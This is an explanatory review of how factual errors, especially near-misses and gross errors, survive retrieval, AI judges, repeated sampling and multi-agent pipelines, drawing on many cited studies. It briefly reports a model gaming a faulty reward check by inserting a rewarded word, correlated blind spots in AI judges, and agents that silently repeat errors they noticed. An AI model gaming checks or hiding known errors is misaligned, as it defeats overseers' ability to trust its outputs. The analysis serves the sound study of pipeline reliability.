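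Models still adopted many of the errors. When GPT-4o knew the right answer but the document contained a wrong one, it gave the wrong answer 58% of the time. Claude 3 Opus did so 29% of the time. A second measure covers all six models and gives figures about half as large: 16% for Claude Opus, 20% for Claude Sonnet, 25% for Gemini 1.5 Flash, 26% for Llama 3, 30% for GPT-4o and 31% for GPT-3.5. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) similarly reports that GPT-4o abandoned correct answers in 57% of cases when all its documents were wrong.

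One *ClashEval* question asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic drug, for treating agitation in adults. The reference answer was 30 mg, but GPT-4 answered 20 mg when it wasn't given a document.

| Dose in the document | Multiple of the reference | GPT-4's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 mg | 0.1 | 20 mg |
| 12 mg | 0.4 | 20 mg |
| 30 mg | 1 | 30 mg |
| 45 mg | 1.5 | 45 mg |
| 300 mg | 10 | 20 mg |

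GPT-4 repeated the smallest error and ignored both tenfold ones. But distance doesn't fully explain its answers, because it repeated 45 mg and rejected 12 mg, which is proportionally closer to its own answer of 20 mg. Perhaps it rejected 12 mg because the question asked for a maximum. A model that associates olanzapine with doses of 20 mg has more reason to doubt a maximum of 12 mg than one of 45 mg.

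But GPT-4 did adopt a tenfold error in the earlier example of the 10,000 metres speed skating record. It also adopted 19.6 seconds, which would mean skating faster than sound, and rejected only 4.9 seconds. Without a document, it answered 49.45 seconds, the same impossible time as the reference. GPT-4 apparently had little information about how long the race takes, so it had little basis for rejecting a wrong time. Even a very large error can pass as plausible when a model has little information about the subject.

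Wu and colleagues measured distance from the model's own answer, not from the truth. If the model's answer is correct, the two distances are the same. But a model whose own answer for the bridge's opening is 1967 is probably more likely to adopt 1966 than 1936, although 1936 is much closer to the truth. GPT-4o answered only 47% of the questions correctly without a document. The results therefore show that models tend to resist claims far from their own answers, which protects them from large errors only when those answers are roughly right.

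Models sometimes corrected absurd errors. On its own, GPT-4 couldn't name Sandy Gumulya as Whitney Jones's doubles partner at a 2007 tennis tournament. It repeated "Sandra Gumulya" from one altered passage, but answered "Sandy Gumulya" when another gave "Sandy Bubbleyumya". It also repeated Sevastopol as a man's birthplace, but answered correctly with Simferopol when the passage gave "Simpsonsopolis". The absurd versions may have kept enough of the original name for GPT-4 to infer it, or the correct name may have remained elsewhere in the passage.

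### Do newer models behave the same way?

The models in *ClashEval* date from 2024 or earlier. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) tested several others, including GPT-5.2, with passages that contradicted the model's own answer plausibly or implausibly. For example, if a model answers that a boulder made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, a plausible contradiction is that Mars's gravity made them, and an implausible one is that they came from a dance party.

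The researchers told the models to answer from their own knowledge, whatever the passage contained. GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% when the passage matched its knowledge, 71.8% when the passage contradicted it implausibly, and 33.7% when the contradiction was plausible. Some of the plausible answers may be correct, because they came from datasets of questions with more than one acceptable answer. But they clearly influenced GPT-5.2 much more than the implausible ones did.

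In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) ran a test closer to *ClashEval*. They gave 14 models a web search tool and rewrote the search results to contain three kinds of wrong answers.

| Wrong answer in the search results | Example for "chancellor of Germany" | Average share adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor | 68.0% |
| Invented or extreme | Teslan Fengrave | 36.9% |
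| Unrelated | 11 | 12.6% |

All 14 models adopted plausible wrong answers most often and unrelated ones least often. A model might reasonably rely on a search result about who is chancellor now, since its training data may be out of date. But even on questions the models answered correctly without searching, they adopted 56.4% of the plausible errors. Without searching, all 14 correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several switched to Albert II, a monkey whose earlier flight didn't reach orbit.

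Models didn't adopt wrong answers steadily less often as the answers got further from the truth. They adopted invented or extreme answers about three times as often as unrelated ones, though a nonexistent politician is hardly closer to the right answer than an unrelated one such as the number 11. An invented name does at least fit a question that asks for a name. The averages combine invented names with extreme numbers, such as the year 54543, so it isn't clear how often models adopted each.

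The same researchers measured error size more precisely in arithmetic, where they altered the output of a program that models used to calculate. The models adopted 35.5% of results that were wrong by a factor of up to 2, and 24.5% of those wrong by a factor of 2 to 101. All 14 models adopted the larger errors less often, but the gap varied widely. Gemini 3.7 Flash adopted 8.3% of the smaller errors and 0.7% of the larger ones, while GPT-5.4 nano adopted 60.4% and 54.7%.

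Stronger models are still vulnerable to plausible errors. On a subset of the search questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 each adopted roughly half of the errors. Even on questions they had answered correctly without searching, they adopted 33% to 40% of the errors.

Errors can also come from the user. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Response to Proactive Correction*, found that Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered 75% of accurate questions, 45% of self-contradictory questions and only 15% of questions with a false premise. They suggest that false premises do more damage because they look plausible, while contradictions are obvious. However, the study compares kinds of error, not sizes, and a self-contradictory question may also contain the correct fact.

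### Tests in which plausibility made little difference

Some tests have found that the plausibility of an error makes almost no difference. In *RAGStress*, Yang, Ma and Du (2026) gave five models 700 multiple-choice exam questions with documents that named a wrong option as correct. The "subtle" documents named the most tempting wrong option, and the "obvious" ones named a clearly worse one. Each model's accuracy differed by at most 1.5 percentage points between the two types of document, and neither type consistently led to lower accuracy.

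The two kinds of document may not have differed much in plausibility. Exam writers usually choose wrong options that could mislead a student, so even the worst one is probably a sensible answer to the question. Claude 3 Haiku wrote the documents, and no human checked whether the "obvious" errors were more obvious. The result is still good evidence that near-misses can lose their advantage when all the wrong answers are of the right kind.

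*RAGStress* also tested documents that gave the right answer and then contradicted it hesitantly, moderately or boldly. Four of the five models did worst with the moderate version. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, scored 41% on it and 56% on each of the others. This test varied how confidently the document stated the error, not how close the error was to the truth.

The model's task also matters. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to turn lists of claims about Czech and Slovak subjects into sentences. Some lists were true, and others contained names, dates or places that the researchers had randomly swapped in. On a five-point scale of faithfulness to the list, the models scored only 0.05 points lower on the false lists.

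Many of the models copied false facts partly because they couldn't tell they were false. But the two largest models copied lists they had labelled false about as faithfully as lists they had labelled true. There were exceptions, such as when a list dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013 and Llama 4 Scout wrote the correct year, 1620.

So implausible errors may be much more likely to survive a step that only rewrites its input than one that answers a question. A model turning the archive summary into a paragraph for the guide may copy 1637 almost as readily as 1936. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, too, models told to answer only from the passage showed no strong preference for plausible passages over implausible ones.

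### Repeating an error after noticing it

Models sometimes repeat an error even after pointing to it in their reasoning. Of the 14 models that Yang, Song and colleagues tested, two versions of Qwen3 write out their reasoning in full. When these two adopted a wrong result from the arithmetic program, their reasoning included a mention of a conflict in 88% to 96% of cases and the correct value in 64% to 73%. But across all 14 models in the search and arithmetic tests, only 4.2% of the answers that repeated an error included a warning to the user.

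The source of a wrong result can matter more than its size. Six models adopted 40.2% of the smaller arithmetic errors when a program returned them, but only 1.8% when the same results appeared as information from the user. The models could use the program in only one of the two conditions, so trust in the program may not be the only reason for the difference. For web search, it made little difference whether the information came from the tool or the user.

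Supporting detail makes an error more persuasive without bringing it closer to the truth. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) gave 31 models false statements about countries' capitals. Replacing a short statement with a fluent passage about the same false claim made every model more likely to adopt the claim, and the probability of the false answer rose by a median of 0.19.

### When the surprising document is right

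A model that rejects implausible claims will also reject some that are surprising but true. To a model trained before an unexpected election result, a true report of it may be as implausible as an invented one. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) describes models that had learned deliberately false updates, such as that Japan's official language is Swedish. While reasoning, the models sometimes recalled an update, labelled it "fictional" and reverted to what they had learned before. This was sensible because the updates were false, but it would be a mistake with a true update.

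A model may also have to follow its documents even when they contradict its stored knowledge, for example when it summarises a novel or applies a company's new rules. When Sun and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to answer only from the passage, it scored about 31 points lower on passages that implausibly contradicted its knowledge than on passages that agreed with it. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, similarly found that models asked to reason from counterfactual premises often used only their stored knowledge.

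The same problem can affect AI judges. In one example from Sun and colleagues, a passage recommended treating toothache with motor oil and sandpaper. A model accurately reported this advice, as its task required, but GPT-4o marked the answer wrong because the advice was dangerous.

Whether a model should trust its documents depends partly on how often they are wrong. Let A₀ be its accuracy without a document, A₊ its accuracy with a correct document and A₋ its accuracy with a wrong one. If a share w of documents is wrong, its average accuracy with documents is (1 − w)A₊ + wA₋. Documents therefore help as long as

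w < (A₊ − A₀)/(A₊ − A₋)

The table applies this formula to results from *RAGStress* and *HealthContradict* (Zhang, Bornet and colleagues, 2025). *HealthContradict* asked models yes/no health questions and gave them real documents that took opposite positions.

| Model and test | No document | Correct document | Wrong document | Documents help if fewer than this share are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
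| Claude Opus 4.6, exam questions | 78.6% | 99.7% | 74.7% | 84% |
| Qwen3-32B, exam questions | 83.1% | 100% | 29.9% | 24% |
| GPT-4o, health questions | 77.5% | 97.5% | 64.5% | 61% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, health questions | 80.2% | 95.5% | 42.3% | 29% |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3-32B both used correct documents very well, but wrong ones hurt Opus far less. A model can therefore resist errors without ignoring good evidence. The percentages in the last column are only a rough guide, because real documents may not resemble those in the tests.

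Making a model more sceptical of documents usually makes it reject correct information more often too. Wu and colleagues compared GPT-4o's confidence in its answers with and without the document and kept the answer in which it was relatively more confident. This reduced the share of wrong answers it adopted from documents, on the second measure above, from 30.4% to 10.7%, but raised the share of cases in which it wrongly kept its own answer from 2.1% to 8.5%. Overall accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4%, partly because the test contained so many wrong documents. These figures suggest that the method would do more harm than good if the document were wrong in fewer than about a quarter of the conflicts where either it or the model is right.

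*Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) takes the opposite approach, training models on text with the names removed so that they recall fewer facts and rely more on documents. These models handled imperfect evidence better than standard ones and declined to answer more reliably. However, a model that knows less about the bridge also has less reason to doubt that it opened in 1637.

Asking a model to look for more evidence may be safer than asking it to check search results against its memory. When Yang, Song and colleagues told six models to compare search results with what they already knew, adoption of plausible errors fell from 75.4% to 67.6%, but accuracy when the results were correct fell from 94.2% to 90.9%. When they told the models to investigate conflicts with further searches, adoption fell only to 70.0%, but accuracy with correct results stayed at 94.2%. The extra searches might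 have helped more if the researchers hadn't altered those results too.

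## What happens to an error over several stages?

Suppose 100 near-misses and 900 gross errors enter a pipeline with three checks. Each check misses half of the near-misses and a tenth of the gross errors. If the checks err independently, 12.5% of the near-misses (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) and 0.1% of the gross errors (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) get through all three. If every check misses the same errors, the second and third checks remove nothing.

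| | Near-misses left | Gross errors left | Near-misses as a share of errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| After three independent checks | 12.5 | 0.9 | 93% |
| After three checks that miss the same errors | 50 | 90 | 36% |

Independent checks remove far more errors of both kinds than checks that all miss the same errors, but near-misses make up a larger share of the errors that remain. A near-miss is five times as likely as a gross error to get past one check, and 125 times as likely to get past three independent checks. If the three checks all miss the same errors, a near-miss is still only five times as likely to get past them.

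Real checks usually fall somewhere between fully independent and identical, partly because some errors are hard for every checker. Suppose half of the near-misses are hard, and each check has a 90% chance of missing one. The other half are easy, and each check has a 10% chance of missing one. The average miss rate is 50%, and multiplying it across three checks suggests that 12.5% of the near-misses survive. The actual figure is (0.9³ + 0.1³)/2, or 36.5%. Multiplying average miss rates underestimates how many errors survive whenever checkers find the same errors hard.

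Errors that each check misses more often don't always survive more often overall. Suppose each of four checks independently misses half of the near-miss errors, but all four miss the same tenth of the gross errors because none of them covers the appendix. Then about 6% of the near-miss errors survive, compared with 10% of the gross errors.

Each check also rejects some correct claims. If one check accepts 93% of them, three independent checks accept only 80%.

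### Do AI judges miss the same errors?

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty automatic checks, cite a finding that nine leading AI judges provide only about two votes' worth of information. It comes from Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026). Kohli gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. Kohli then calculated how many independent judges the panel was worth:

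n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges count as nine independent judges if φ is 0 and as only one if φ is 1. Kohli measured a φ of 0.39, which makes nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones.

In a pipeline where any check can reject a claim, how often all the judges are wrong at once matters more than how often each one is wrong. Each of the nine judges was wrong on 28% to 36% of the items. If their errors were independent, all nine would be wrong on 0.04 items out of 1,000, but they were all wrong on 51.

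Some of those 51 may not be clear mistakes, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. But Kohli found that the level of disagreement on each item explained only 7% to 14% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges.

Newer and more accurate judges can share even more of their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Leading models from different developers shared about as many errors as models from the same developer. Faulty reference answers may explain part of this overlap, because when judges are rarely wrong, even a few faulty references would account for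 a large share of their apparent shared errors.

With two checks that each have a miss rate m, and a correlation ρ between their misses, the share of errors that gets past both is

P(both miss) = m² + ρm(1 − m)

If ρ is 0.56 for both kinds of error in the opening example, two checks leave 39 near-misses and 54 gross errors, compared with 25 and 9 if the checks were independent. A near-miss is then about 6.5 times as likely as a gross error to survive both checks, only slightly more than the five times for a single check. These figures are only illustrative because the correlation comes from a different task. Neither Kohli nor Hossain and colleagues compared small errors with large ones, so judges' mistakes may be more correlated for one kind than the other.

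A weaker judge can be a useful second check if it makes different mistakes. The correlation between a leading model's errors and a small open model's was only 0.07. When Hossain and colleagues added five small models to six leading ones, the number of effective votes doubled from 1.9 to 3.8. The mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a majority vote of just GPT, Claude and Grok. On a second set of comparisons, the mixed panel was right more often than those three, 71.3% of the time compared with 68.0%.

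### Trying again until the check passes

When a check rejects a draft, a pipeline may have the model try again until a draft passes. Suppose 30% of a model's drafts are correct, 20% are near-misses and 50% are gross errors. The check accepts all the correct drafts, half of the near-misses and a tenth of the gross errors. With one attempt at each of 100 questions, the pipeline produces 30 correct answers, 10 near-misses and 5 gross errors, and leaves 55 questions unanswered. If it keeps trying until every question has an accepted answer, it produces about 67 correct answers, 22 near-misses and 11 gross errors. Near-misses are 29% of the wrong drafts but two thirds of the wrong answers.

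More attempts can't improve on this. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyses the same process with p for the share of drafts that are correct, τ for the share of correct drafts that the check accepts, and f for its miss rate. The chance that an accepted draft is correct is then

τp / (τp + f(1 − p))

The number of attempts doesn't appear in this formula. A few attempts work almost as well as they would with a perfect check, because a wrong draft rarely passes in so few tries. With many attempts, accuracy reaches a limit that only a better model or a better check can raise.

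*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured this ceiling for computer programs. Models kept writing programs until one passed a benchmark's original tests, and the researchers then ran a much larger set of tests to check whether it worked. Several weaker models couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o, even with unlimited attempts. Problems that needed many attempts tended to be harder, and the programs that passed the original tests on those problems were more likely to be wrong. When the researchers subtracted points for wrong programs that passed, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and for some weak models it was zero.

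They also found that, among programs that passed the tests, those by weaker models were more often wrong. This is consistent with Zhou and colleagues' finding that judges miss a larger share of stronger models' errors, because weaker models make more errors to begin with.

The errors that survive this process are the ones the check doesn't cover, and they can be large. One program in Wen and colleagues' experiment passed all the evaluators' tests but was far from correct. Stroebl and colleagues didn't sort the surviving programs by how wrong they were.

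*Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes a similar limit in maths. Solutions scored worse when people marked them than when a program did. This gap remained however many attempts the models had, and it was wider on harder problems.

Repeating the same check on a draft can't replace adding a different check, because the repeated results aren't independent. For example, when Park and colleagues tested a model repeatedly, it kept missing many of the same omissions.

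Training a model against a faulty check repeats this selection many times. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the kind of error a check makes matters more than how often it makes one. In one study they cite, a model received the wrong reward on 40% of its questions and still reached 72% on a maths test, compared with 76% when every reward was correct. In another, the check wrongly accepted any answer that contained a certain word. The model learned to use the word, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% when it trained with an accurate check. A check that consistently misses one recognisable kind of error may therefore do more damage in training than one that makes more mistakes at random.

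### Following altered figures through four agents

*The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) reports the most detailed test of a whole pipeline. Four AI agents worked in sequence to produce financial reports. A Researcher, the only agent that saw the company filings, extracted figures from them. An Analyst calculated changes and ratios from those figures, a Writer turned the results into a report, and a Reviewer checked that the report was consistent.

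Singh and Pawar altered 346 of the Researcher's figures before the Analyst received them. They moved dollar amounts and other large numbers up or down by 15% to 40%, and percentages by 3 to 12 percentage points. They then tested two ways of finding the errors at each stage. GPT-4o looked for suspicious claims without seeing the correct figures, and a program compared the numbers in the text with the correct ones.

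| Text | Flagged by GPT-4o | Flagged by the program | Flagged by either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher's figures | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst's calculations | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer's report | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer's final version | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Singh and Pawar argue that errors become harder to find as they change form. In their example, a report gives Boeing's costs as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The Analyst calculates an 8.3% increase from the wrong figure, the Writer attributes the increase to supply problems, and the Reviewer approves the text because it is consistent. By then, a checker would have to work backwards from the percentage to find the error.

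This explanation is plausible, but some of the undetected errors may have disappeared. In a later run without any checks, only 60.7% of the altered figures were still in the final report. If the Writer omitted a figure, there may have been nothing to flag, so the 23.7% that neither method flagged at the end aren't necessarily hidden errors in the finished text. Singh and Pawar also give no false alarm rate for GPT-4o, so it isn't clear how much of its 72% came from a tendency to flag correct figures too.

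Singh and Pawar also had four other models look for errors in the Researcher's figures. These models caught 49% to 86% of the altered dollar amounts and 71% to 98% of the altered percentages. They think this is because a large company's costs could easily be 13% higher, whereas a percentage that has moved by several points often looks wrong. This supports the idea that plausible errors are harder to catch, but it compares different kinds of figure, not small and large changes to the same kind. A shift of 3 to 12 points can also be a very large change if the original percentage was small. The comparison covers only the first stage, so it doesn't show which errors survived to the end.

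### Do earlier checks work better?

Singh and Pawar next used four agents, all running Gemini 2.5 Flash, and placed a check, which they call a gate, after each of the first three. Each gate was a program that compared the numbers with reference values and sent the next agent instructions on what to correct. The first gate caught 75.4% of the altered figures, the second 51.7% and the third 10.7%.

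One proposed way to predict how many errors survive is to multiply the gates' miss rates, which gives 0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893, or 10.6%. This works only if the gates miss errors independently. In that case, at least one gate would have caught 89% of the altered figures, but the three together caught 76.9%, barely more than the first alone. The second and third gates caught only about 6% of the figures that the first had missed, which is unsurprising because all three used the same program.

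The measured survival was 16.2%. Singh and Pawar attribute the difference from 10.6% to figures that the gates missed because an agent had rounded or reformatted them. But the gates' miss rates already include those figures, so rounding and reformatting can't explain the difference.

Their claim that nearly 90% of errors can't be recovered once they are in prose also rests on the third gate's low catch rate of 10.7%. That rate appears to be a share of all 346 altered figures, but only 24.6% of them were still in the text when the Writer had finished. If it is, the third gate caught over two fifths of the altered figures that remained. In the first experiment, where nothing had corrected the errors, a similar program flagged 65.0% of the altered figures in the Writer's report.

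Singh and Pawar's main result is that 16.2% of the errors survived with gates between the agents, compared with 58.4% with a single check at the end. They conclude that the timing of a check matters more than the method. However, the check at the end could only flag errors, because no agent came after it to correct them. Without any check, 60.7% of the errors survived, and the small difference from 58.4% is probably chance. The experiment therefore compares correcting errors with not correcting them. To isolate timing, the final check would need to send the report back for correction.

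Early checking probably helps, since the program flagged 91.9% of the altered figures at the first stage and only 67.1% at the last. But the benefit is likely smaller than the difference between 58.4% and 16.2%.

Correcting errors between agents made the reports less consistent. Those from the pipeline with gates scored 3.93 out of 5 for consistency, compared with 4.44 for those with the check at the end. In 87 of the 266 cases where a gate caught an error, the agents removed the wrong figure but didn't replace it with the right one. Even so, 69% of the reports with gates contained none of the planted errors, compared with 20% of those with the check at the end.

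The gates accepted any number within 2% of the reference. A check of the bridge's opening year with the same tolerance would reject 1637 but accept every year from 1899 to 1975. Singh and Pawar didn't test changes below 5%, but they expect their gates would catch fewer of them.

### Models of how errors spread

A visitors' guide might draw on several summaries, and its editor might read all of them as well as the writer's draft. Multiplying miss rates along a single line doesn't describe such a system. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, developed a model called REPA for systems like this. They ran each task twice, once normally and once with a planted error, and had another AI model score how much each agent's input and output differed between the two runs. They used these scores to estimate how strongly each agent passes on a change in its input.

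In a simple chain, REPA multiplies these effects. If the guide's writer passes on 80% of a change in the archive summary and the editor passes on 50% of a change in the draft, 40% of the original change reaches the final guide. If the editor also reads the summary directly, REPA adds the effect of that second route. In matrix form, the sum over all routes is

S = I + W + W² + …

where W contains the effect of each agent on the ones that read its output, and each further power covers routes that are one step longer. The sum ends with the longest route.

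Yu and colleagues tested REPA on three Qwen models in six kinds of multi-agent system. Its predictions of which set-ups would pass on the most error had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured results, compared with 0.47 for a model that predicted the final output directly from the initial change. REPA was less reliable at predicting the amount of error, with an average prediction error that ranged from 0.02 to 0.49 across ten subjects.

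Planted errors lowered average accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points when they were in the input shared by every agent, but by only about 2 to 4 points when a single agent received them. Another reason several checks may fail together is that they may all rely on the same faulty source.

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model an error more like an infection. At each round, every agent has a probability s of holding the false claim. For agent i, the probability at the next round is

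sᵢ(t + 1) = (1 − δ)sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t))[1 − ∏ⱼ(1 − βsⱼ(t))]

The first part is the chance that an agent already holds the claim and keeps it, where δ is the rate at which agents drop it. The second part is the chance that an agent newly adopts the claim from at least one agent j whose messages it reads, where β is the chance of adopting it from any one of them. If β is 0.5 and an agent reads two others that both hold the claim, the chance of adoption is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5, or 75%. An extra source that repeats the error therefore gives each agent that reads it another chance to adopt the error, unlike an extra check, which gives the system another chance to remove it.

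In the runs used to fit the model, β was between 0.37 and 0.92, and δ was at most 0.025, so agents rarely dropped a claim once they had adopted it. The model predicts early growth when βρ is greater than δ, where ρ depends on how the agents are connected. If four agents all read each other, ρ is 3. In a one-way pipeline, ρ is 0 because no output returns to an earlier agent. We therefore can't use the rule to tell a safe one-way pipeline from a dangerous one, even though an error can still pass from one end to the other.

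In experiments on six multi-agent frameworks, Xie and colleagues found that falsehoods usually spread when they fitted their context and mostly did not when they were stated plainly. This agrees with the evidence that fitting the context helps an error get past a single check. But they varied how the falsehood fitted into the conversation, not how far it was from the truth.

Neither model includes the size of the error as a separate influence on whether agents accept it. In Xie and colleagues' model, near-misses could have a higher β or a lower δ than gross errors, but someone would have to measure both. REPA has a deeper problem because it assumes that an agent passes on a fixed proportion of any change, so doubling the change in the input doubles the predicted change in the output. That assumption fails for an agent that copies 1936 but corrects 1637.

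### Repeating an error or reporting it?

A study of how errors spread has to distinguish between agents that accept a false claim and agents that point out the error. In *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026), Rodrigues withdrew an earlier conclusion because the analysis behind it had not made this distinction. The experiments used trip-planning teams of three agents, including a booking agent whose instructions named the wrong destination. The original paper reported that agents made more false statements when each could read everything the others wrote, and concluded that the booking agent's error had contaminated the team.

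An AI judge had counted errors by flagging any statement that contradicted the facts. If the planner wrote that the booking record listed Lisbon but the task specified Barcelona, the judge could count this as an error, even though the planner had caught the mistake. The outputs behind the original paper no longer existed, so Rodrigues had three AI judges re-score 1,832 outputs from a later version of the experiment. The judges labelled whether each output asserted a wrong value itself or attributed it to another source.

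| What counts as an error | Change in error rate when agents read everything |
|---|---|
| Any contradiction, original judge | +0.27 |
| Any mention of a wrong value, new judges | +0.20 |
| Only wrong values that the agent states as its own | −0.02 |

The last change wasn't statistically significant. When the agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, the planner and advisor produced 50 outputs after reading the booking agent's messages. According to the judges, 49 of these attributed the wrong destination to another source, and none stated it as fact. With Llama 3.3 70B, 2 of 40 outputs stated it as fact.

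This doesn't show that errors rarely spread, because the agents had the correct destination in their own task and an instruction to flag discrepancies, so they could see the conflict without looking anything up. The result for Haiku comes from only 10 trials in which agents read everything, and no human has checked the new labels. In a later set of trials, reading everything slightly reduced or slightly increased the number of adopted errors, depending on whether both judges or only one had to count them.

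The same problem could affect other measurements. Singh and Pawar appear to have measured survival by searching for the altered number, which would also count a report that quoted the number to dispute it. Xie and colleagues avoided this by excluding explicit rejections.

A fall in the average error score also doesn't show which errors have gone. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) had up to three different models answer a question in turn, each with access to the question and all earlier answers. In chains of three, the average hallucination score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last. Accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. Unlike Singh and Pawar's agents, the later models could return to the original question, which may have helped them correct mistakes. But the score is an average over all the claims in an answer, so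 it would also fall if a later model kept an error and added correct claims.

### Small and large errors across stages

None of these studies compared how often small and large errors survive a whole pipeline, and no other published experiment appears to have done so. Singh and Pawar came closest, because they changed figures by different amounts and recorded every change, but they report only the overall survival rate. Their records could show whether a figure that was 15% out survived more often than one that was 40% out, although both errors are large compared with a date that is one year off.

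The best evidence from natural errors is indirect. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced failed AI agent runs back to the mistakes that caused them. In one collection of runs, a fabricated fact led to a visible problem after a median of 5 steps, and a misread observation after 8.5. A misread observation starts from something real, so it may often be closer to the truth than a fabrication, but the comparison doesn't measure how close either one was. It also covers only 10 misread observations and 25 fabrications, all from failed runs, so it leaves out every error that an agent corrected in time.

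Evidence against the error was often available. In one of the two agent systems, 90% of the failed runs contained contradicting evidence that the agents didn't use. The agents in that system noticed that something was wrong in 41% of its runs, but they didn't respond effectively.

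## When do obvious errors travel as far, and which errors do more harm?

Near-miss errors survive a pipeline more often than gross errors only if some step removes more of the gross ones. If nobody checks the visitors' guide, an obvious error like 1637 reaches the public as easily as a near miss like 1936.

### Nonsense that nobody stopped

"Vegetative electron microscopy" doesn't mean anything, but by April 2025 the phrase was in 22 scientific papers. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, traced it to two unrelated accidents. Software that digitised two papers from the 1950s read across a column break and joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in the next. Decades later the phrase turned up in Iranian papers, probably through a mistranslation of "scanning electron microscopy", which is a real technique, because the Farsi words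 for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot.

Language models then learned the phrase. When Snoswell and colleagues gave models snippets of the original papers to complete, GPT-2 didn't produce it, but GPT-3 consistently did. The phrase persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The most likely source is CommonCrawl, a vast collection of web pages used to train models, gathered by a program that copies pages whether or not they make sense.

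Retraction Watch (2025) reports that the phrase got past reviewers and editors at several journals. In some cases there may have been no real check. Springer Nature retracted one paper after an investigation raised concerns about compromised peer review. But an editor-in-chief at Elsevier considered the phrase in a paper about cellulose made by bacteria, and accepted it as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures". Elsevier later issued a correction.

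This may not have been a gross error by every measure. The phrase is meaningless, but in Farsi it differs from the right term by only one dot, and it looks plausible among other technical terms. Some readers may have accepted it for the same reason they accept near-misses.

Once someone has noticed a piece of nonsense, other copies of it are at least easy to find. The automated Problematic Paper Screener now searches 130 million articles every week for this phrase and others like it. A search like this couldn't pick out a guide that gives 1936 instead of 1937, because 1936 is the right year for many other things.

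A check can also respond to the form of an answer instead of its content. Gupta and Joshi survey studies in which AI verifiers sometimes accept answers with no content at all. A near-miss error has no advantage over an obvious one against such a check.

### When people choose what to pass on

On social media, surprise may help a falsehood spread. In *The spread of true and false news online*, Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018) followed about 126,000 retweet chains of stories that fact-checkers had investigated. People were 70% more likely to retweet false stories than true ones, even after the researchers allowed for differences between the accounts that posted them. True stories rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1% of false ones routinely reached 1,000 to 100,000.

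Vosoughi and colleagues measured novelty by comparing the topics of these stories with those of tweets that about 5,000 users could have seen in the previous 60 days. False stories differed more from the earlier tweets than true stories did, and drew replies that expressed more surprise and disgust. The researchers don't claim that novelty caused the extra sharing.

If novelty does help, an outrageous falsehood could spread further than a near-miss, since hardly anyone would be surprised to read that a bridge opened in 1936. But this study compared false stories with true ones, not large errors with small ones. The little evidence on size is mixed:

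- *Believability and Harmfulness Shape the Virality of Misleading Social Media Posts* (2023) found that, among misleading tweets, those that were easy to believe spread further. Those that people perceived as harmful spread less.
- *A study on information disorders on social networks* (2023) compared false, imprecise and true posts in Chile. False posts reached the most people, but the differences between false and imprecise posts weren't statistically significant.
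- In the experiment by Nahar and colleagues described earlier, people shared AI answers with minor and major errors about equally often.

Even the finding that false news spreads further than true news depends on which posts researchers collect. In *Diffusion of Community Fact-Checked Misinformation on Twitter* (2022), tweets that volunteer fact-checkers marked as misleading received about 37% fewer retweets than those they marked as not misleading. This may be partly because volunteers tend to check posts from influential accounts, while professional fact-checkers tend to check posts shared by less influential users. Vosoughi and colleagues had tried to rule out this kind of problem by having students check 13,240 more chains that no fact-checking organisation had covered, and the results were nearly identical.

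In a simple pipeline, each check can only remove errors, but most users of a social network have no duty to reject anything. They see many claims and pass on a few, and a single claim can end up with thousands of copies. Each copy is another exposure, which can make people more likely to believe the claim. Juul and Ugander's *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size* (2021) suggests that true and false news spread in much the same way and differ mainly in how infectious they are. In Xie and colleagues' model of AI agents, greater infectiousness would correspond to a higher β, the chance of adopting a claim from any one source.

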